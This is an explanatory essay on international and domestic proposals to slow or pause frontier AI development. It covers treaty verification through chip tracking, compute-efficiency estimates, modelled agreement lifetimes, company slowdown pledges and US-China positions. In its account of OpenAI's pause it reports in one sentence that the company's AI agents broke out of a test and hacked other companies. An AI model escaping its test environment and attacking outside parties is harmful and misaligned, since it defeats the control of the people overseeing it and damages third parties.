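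To enforce the limits, states would have to find existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid some research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would interview researchers and listen to whistleblowers to find violations. A council led by the United States and China would govern the system. Members could punish a violator with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt its project.

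The ENMOD Convention has none of this machinery. The draft treaty would require much more of governments. Its authors acknowledge that people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

Governments would also need to know how such a treaty would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none specified when the whole treaty would lapse because it had served its purpose. For AI, he recommends limits that last for a fixed period. A new organisation, founded at the start of that period, would set the conditions for developing AI safely once the limits expired. Members could withdraw early in extraordinary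 circumstances with four months' notice, a period Finke chose because it is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

### How long limits on chips would work

Both proposals would weaken if researchers found ways to train good models with fewer chips. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To see what this implies, suppose that a frontier model needs 100,000 chips today and that anyone may own 16 similar chips without inspection. If the requirement falls threefold every year, 16 chips will be enough after

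ln(100,000 ÷ 16) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 8 years.

If it falls sixtyfold, this takes only about two years. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the same point in about four years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. Reproducing a model that the treaty permitted might do no harm, but the same improvements would let a larger secret project build a better model.

A pause of ten years would therefore probably need limits on research as well as on chips, and research is harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that inspectors can stop people from using a forbidden algorithm on monitored chips but cannot stop them from inventing one in a secret data centre. Relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so intelligence agencies might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Such programmes would be harder to detect if AI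 systems could do the research themselves.

Governments also have to act before anyone trains a model that is too dangerous to use. *The Closing Window* points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. A leading open model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors can count the nuclear material when a country gives up a bomb, but they can't prove that every copy of a model is gone once someone has copied it.

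*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a different source of strain. It assumes that two rivals pause their AI research but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. Neither gets ahead during the pause, but as their stocks of chips grow, a rival that broke the agreement could advance faster. The other would have less time to respond, so it would need to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth.

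In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the two sides would never have reason to begin. He made up the payoffs and took other figures from a scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more useful, and it suggests that a treaty should restrict the supply of training chips and not just their use, as the hardwired pause would.

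### Who would control a restart

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks there is a strong case for governments to build the ability to slow or stop AI development, even if they do not yet know whether they will need it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he argued that if humanity can survive only by slowing down, ruling that out in effect means accepting that "our plan is to die".

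Carlsmith is much less sure that they would use the brakes well. A simple halt needs only a rule against further progress. For development to continue once it is safe, somebody has to test and approve new models, and an international body might be unable to do that unless countries shared their algorithms and other secrets. He fears that this would concentrate AI development, and the power that comes with it, in very few hands. The draft treaty's two-country council would have such power. Its drafters admit that the treaty would create some authoritarian risk, but think the present course would create more.

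Carlsmith also worries that democracies might slow down while authoritarian governments kept going. A treaty that everyone obeyed would avoid this, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can sign a treaty and cheat while an open one trusts it. Strict international control would make it harder for a dictatorship to cheat, but it would also give the controllers more power to abuse, which is his other worry.

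The ENMOD Convention gave no organisation power over the atmosphere, and a country that obeyed it while others cheated would have lost only a weather weapon of doubtful use. AI could give much more power to whoever ran or broke an agreement to pause it, so even people who fear the technology have reasons to hesitate over a pause.

### Attempts to slow AI since 2023

In March 2023, in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers did not stop. Most of the signatories did not control the work they wanted to pause, unlike the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium.

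On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, proposed that the main AI laboratories set up a way to slow or pause frontier training together to gain time for safety research, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The company was worried that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human help. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that earlier alarms had not come true, since people were still alive and American unemployment was only 4.3 percent. Low unemployment is weak evidence about the risk of losing control of a more capable system, but failed predictions make it harder to persuade governments.

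That month, the US Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which then had to withdraw its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that two of the country's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days. Officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. The episode is good evidence that a government can interrupt a profitable AI service at short notice, but the interruption was brief and concerned access to finished models.

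OpenAI voluntarily and briefly paused the training of new models to strengthen security after its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says the pause affected the company's biggest training run and lasted a few weeks. She also reports that outside testers could not tell whether the resulting model, Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The company's 2025 safety rules allow it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

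This pause is better evidence of restraint than most of the biological cases in one respect, because OpenAI gave up valuable time in a commercial race. But the pause was even shorter than the seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA, and OpenAI's rivals did not have to wait.

In September 2026 the heads of several companies asked for a common slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, safety standards shared among democracies, and ways to make Chinese developers comply. Anthropic immediately committed to the monitors, and OpenAI said it would follow. Executives at Microsoft and SpaceX also supported some kind of slowdown.

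Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, suspected that the two largest start-ups wanted rules to keep out competitors. A warning can be true even if it serves the company that gives it, and these companies' share prices and stock-market plans gave them reasons to keep quiet. Their conduct is better evidence than their motives. In a second essay, Amodei set out five elements he thinks any AI law should contain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was meanwhile racing towards superintelligence.

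The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes these safeguards as sensible but notes that nothing compels a company to adopt them. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors may find that a company is taking too many risks, but the accord does not require the company to train more slowly.

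Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban building new AI computing capacity in the United States, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The bill has not become law.

### The American and Chinese positions

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI through regulation. President Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026 and said the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also argued that existing laws prohibit dangerous technologies. Chinese leaders appear to see the contest similarly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two sides moving further apart.

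How much the United States would lose by slowing down alone is uncertain. The draft treaty proposal estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. It expects limits on American companies' compute to shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind and takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped, but he took both numbers from the AI Futures Project, so they do not independently confirm ChinaTalk's view. If any of these estimates is roughly right, the United States could slow down briefly without China and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead during a ten-year pause.

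The two governments have cooperated on AI in one narrow area. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about using nuclear weapons. More recent talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners have covered financial stability and misuse by criminals or terrorists, and The Korea Times suggests extending those talks to loss of control over AI.

A treaty would face obstacles in Washington as well. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, called a treaty a non-starter in an interview with Shapira, published as *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. The Senate would have to approve it, and nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped. Harris expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI disaster kills many people.

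The Washington Free Beacon adds that American power did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because allies gave up the bomb in return for protection. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such protection from the other. Each would need another reason to comply with limits on AI, such as fear of losing control of its own systems.

Trager (2026), an Oxford specialist in AI governance writing in Foreign Affairs, also sees little hope of a binding treaty at present. He proposes an organisation like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A paragraph in a summit declaration created it in 1989, without a treaty. It checks whether governments regulate their banks properly, without sending inspectors into the banks, and lists the countries that fall short. Banks then avoid the listed countries, and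 about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the standards.

Under an AI version, governments would require outside safety tests and close supervision of self-improving systems. Members could refuse to trade chips, cloud computing or advanced models with countries that did not. Trager thinks that governments could set it up within months and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

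This is much easier to imagine than a ten-year pause, but would do less. It is easy to check whether a country has passed a law, but much harder to check whether its government is obeying it. The Soviet Union publicly promised to give up biological weapons but secretly developed them through Biopreparat. Trager would also use data from the companies that supply computing power, which might reveal a private project but is less likely to reveal one in a military data centre.

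### What is binding today

State laws in the US now require some openness from AI developers. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, Tam's legal summary from November 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut requires channels for employees to report risks. Bills in Congress would let officials suspend dangerous systems, but none has passed. None of the state duties Tam describes limits how much compute a company may use or how capable its next model may be.

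The limits that most directly slow frontier training today are the export controls that the United States and its allies imposed on China to keep their lead. These controls have cut Chinese companies off from many advanced chips and from parts of the supply chain. The countries that imposed them have not given up anything they wanted to build, so the controls are not an example of restraint. But they show that a few governments can use the chip supply chain to hold back a powerful rival. They also give that rival a reason to make its own chips. Fithian thinks that, because of these restrictions, China has probably come closer than any other country to a complete domestic supply chain, and if China completes it, both pause proposals will lose much of their means of enforcement.
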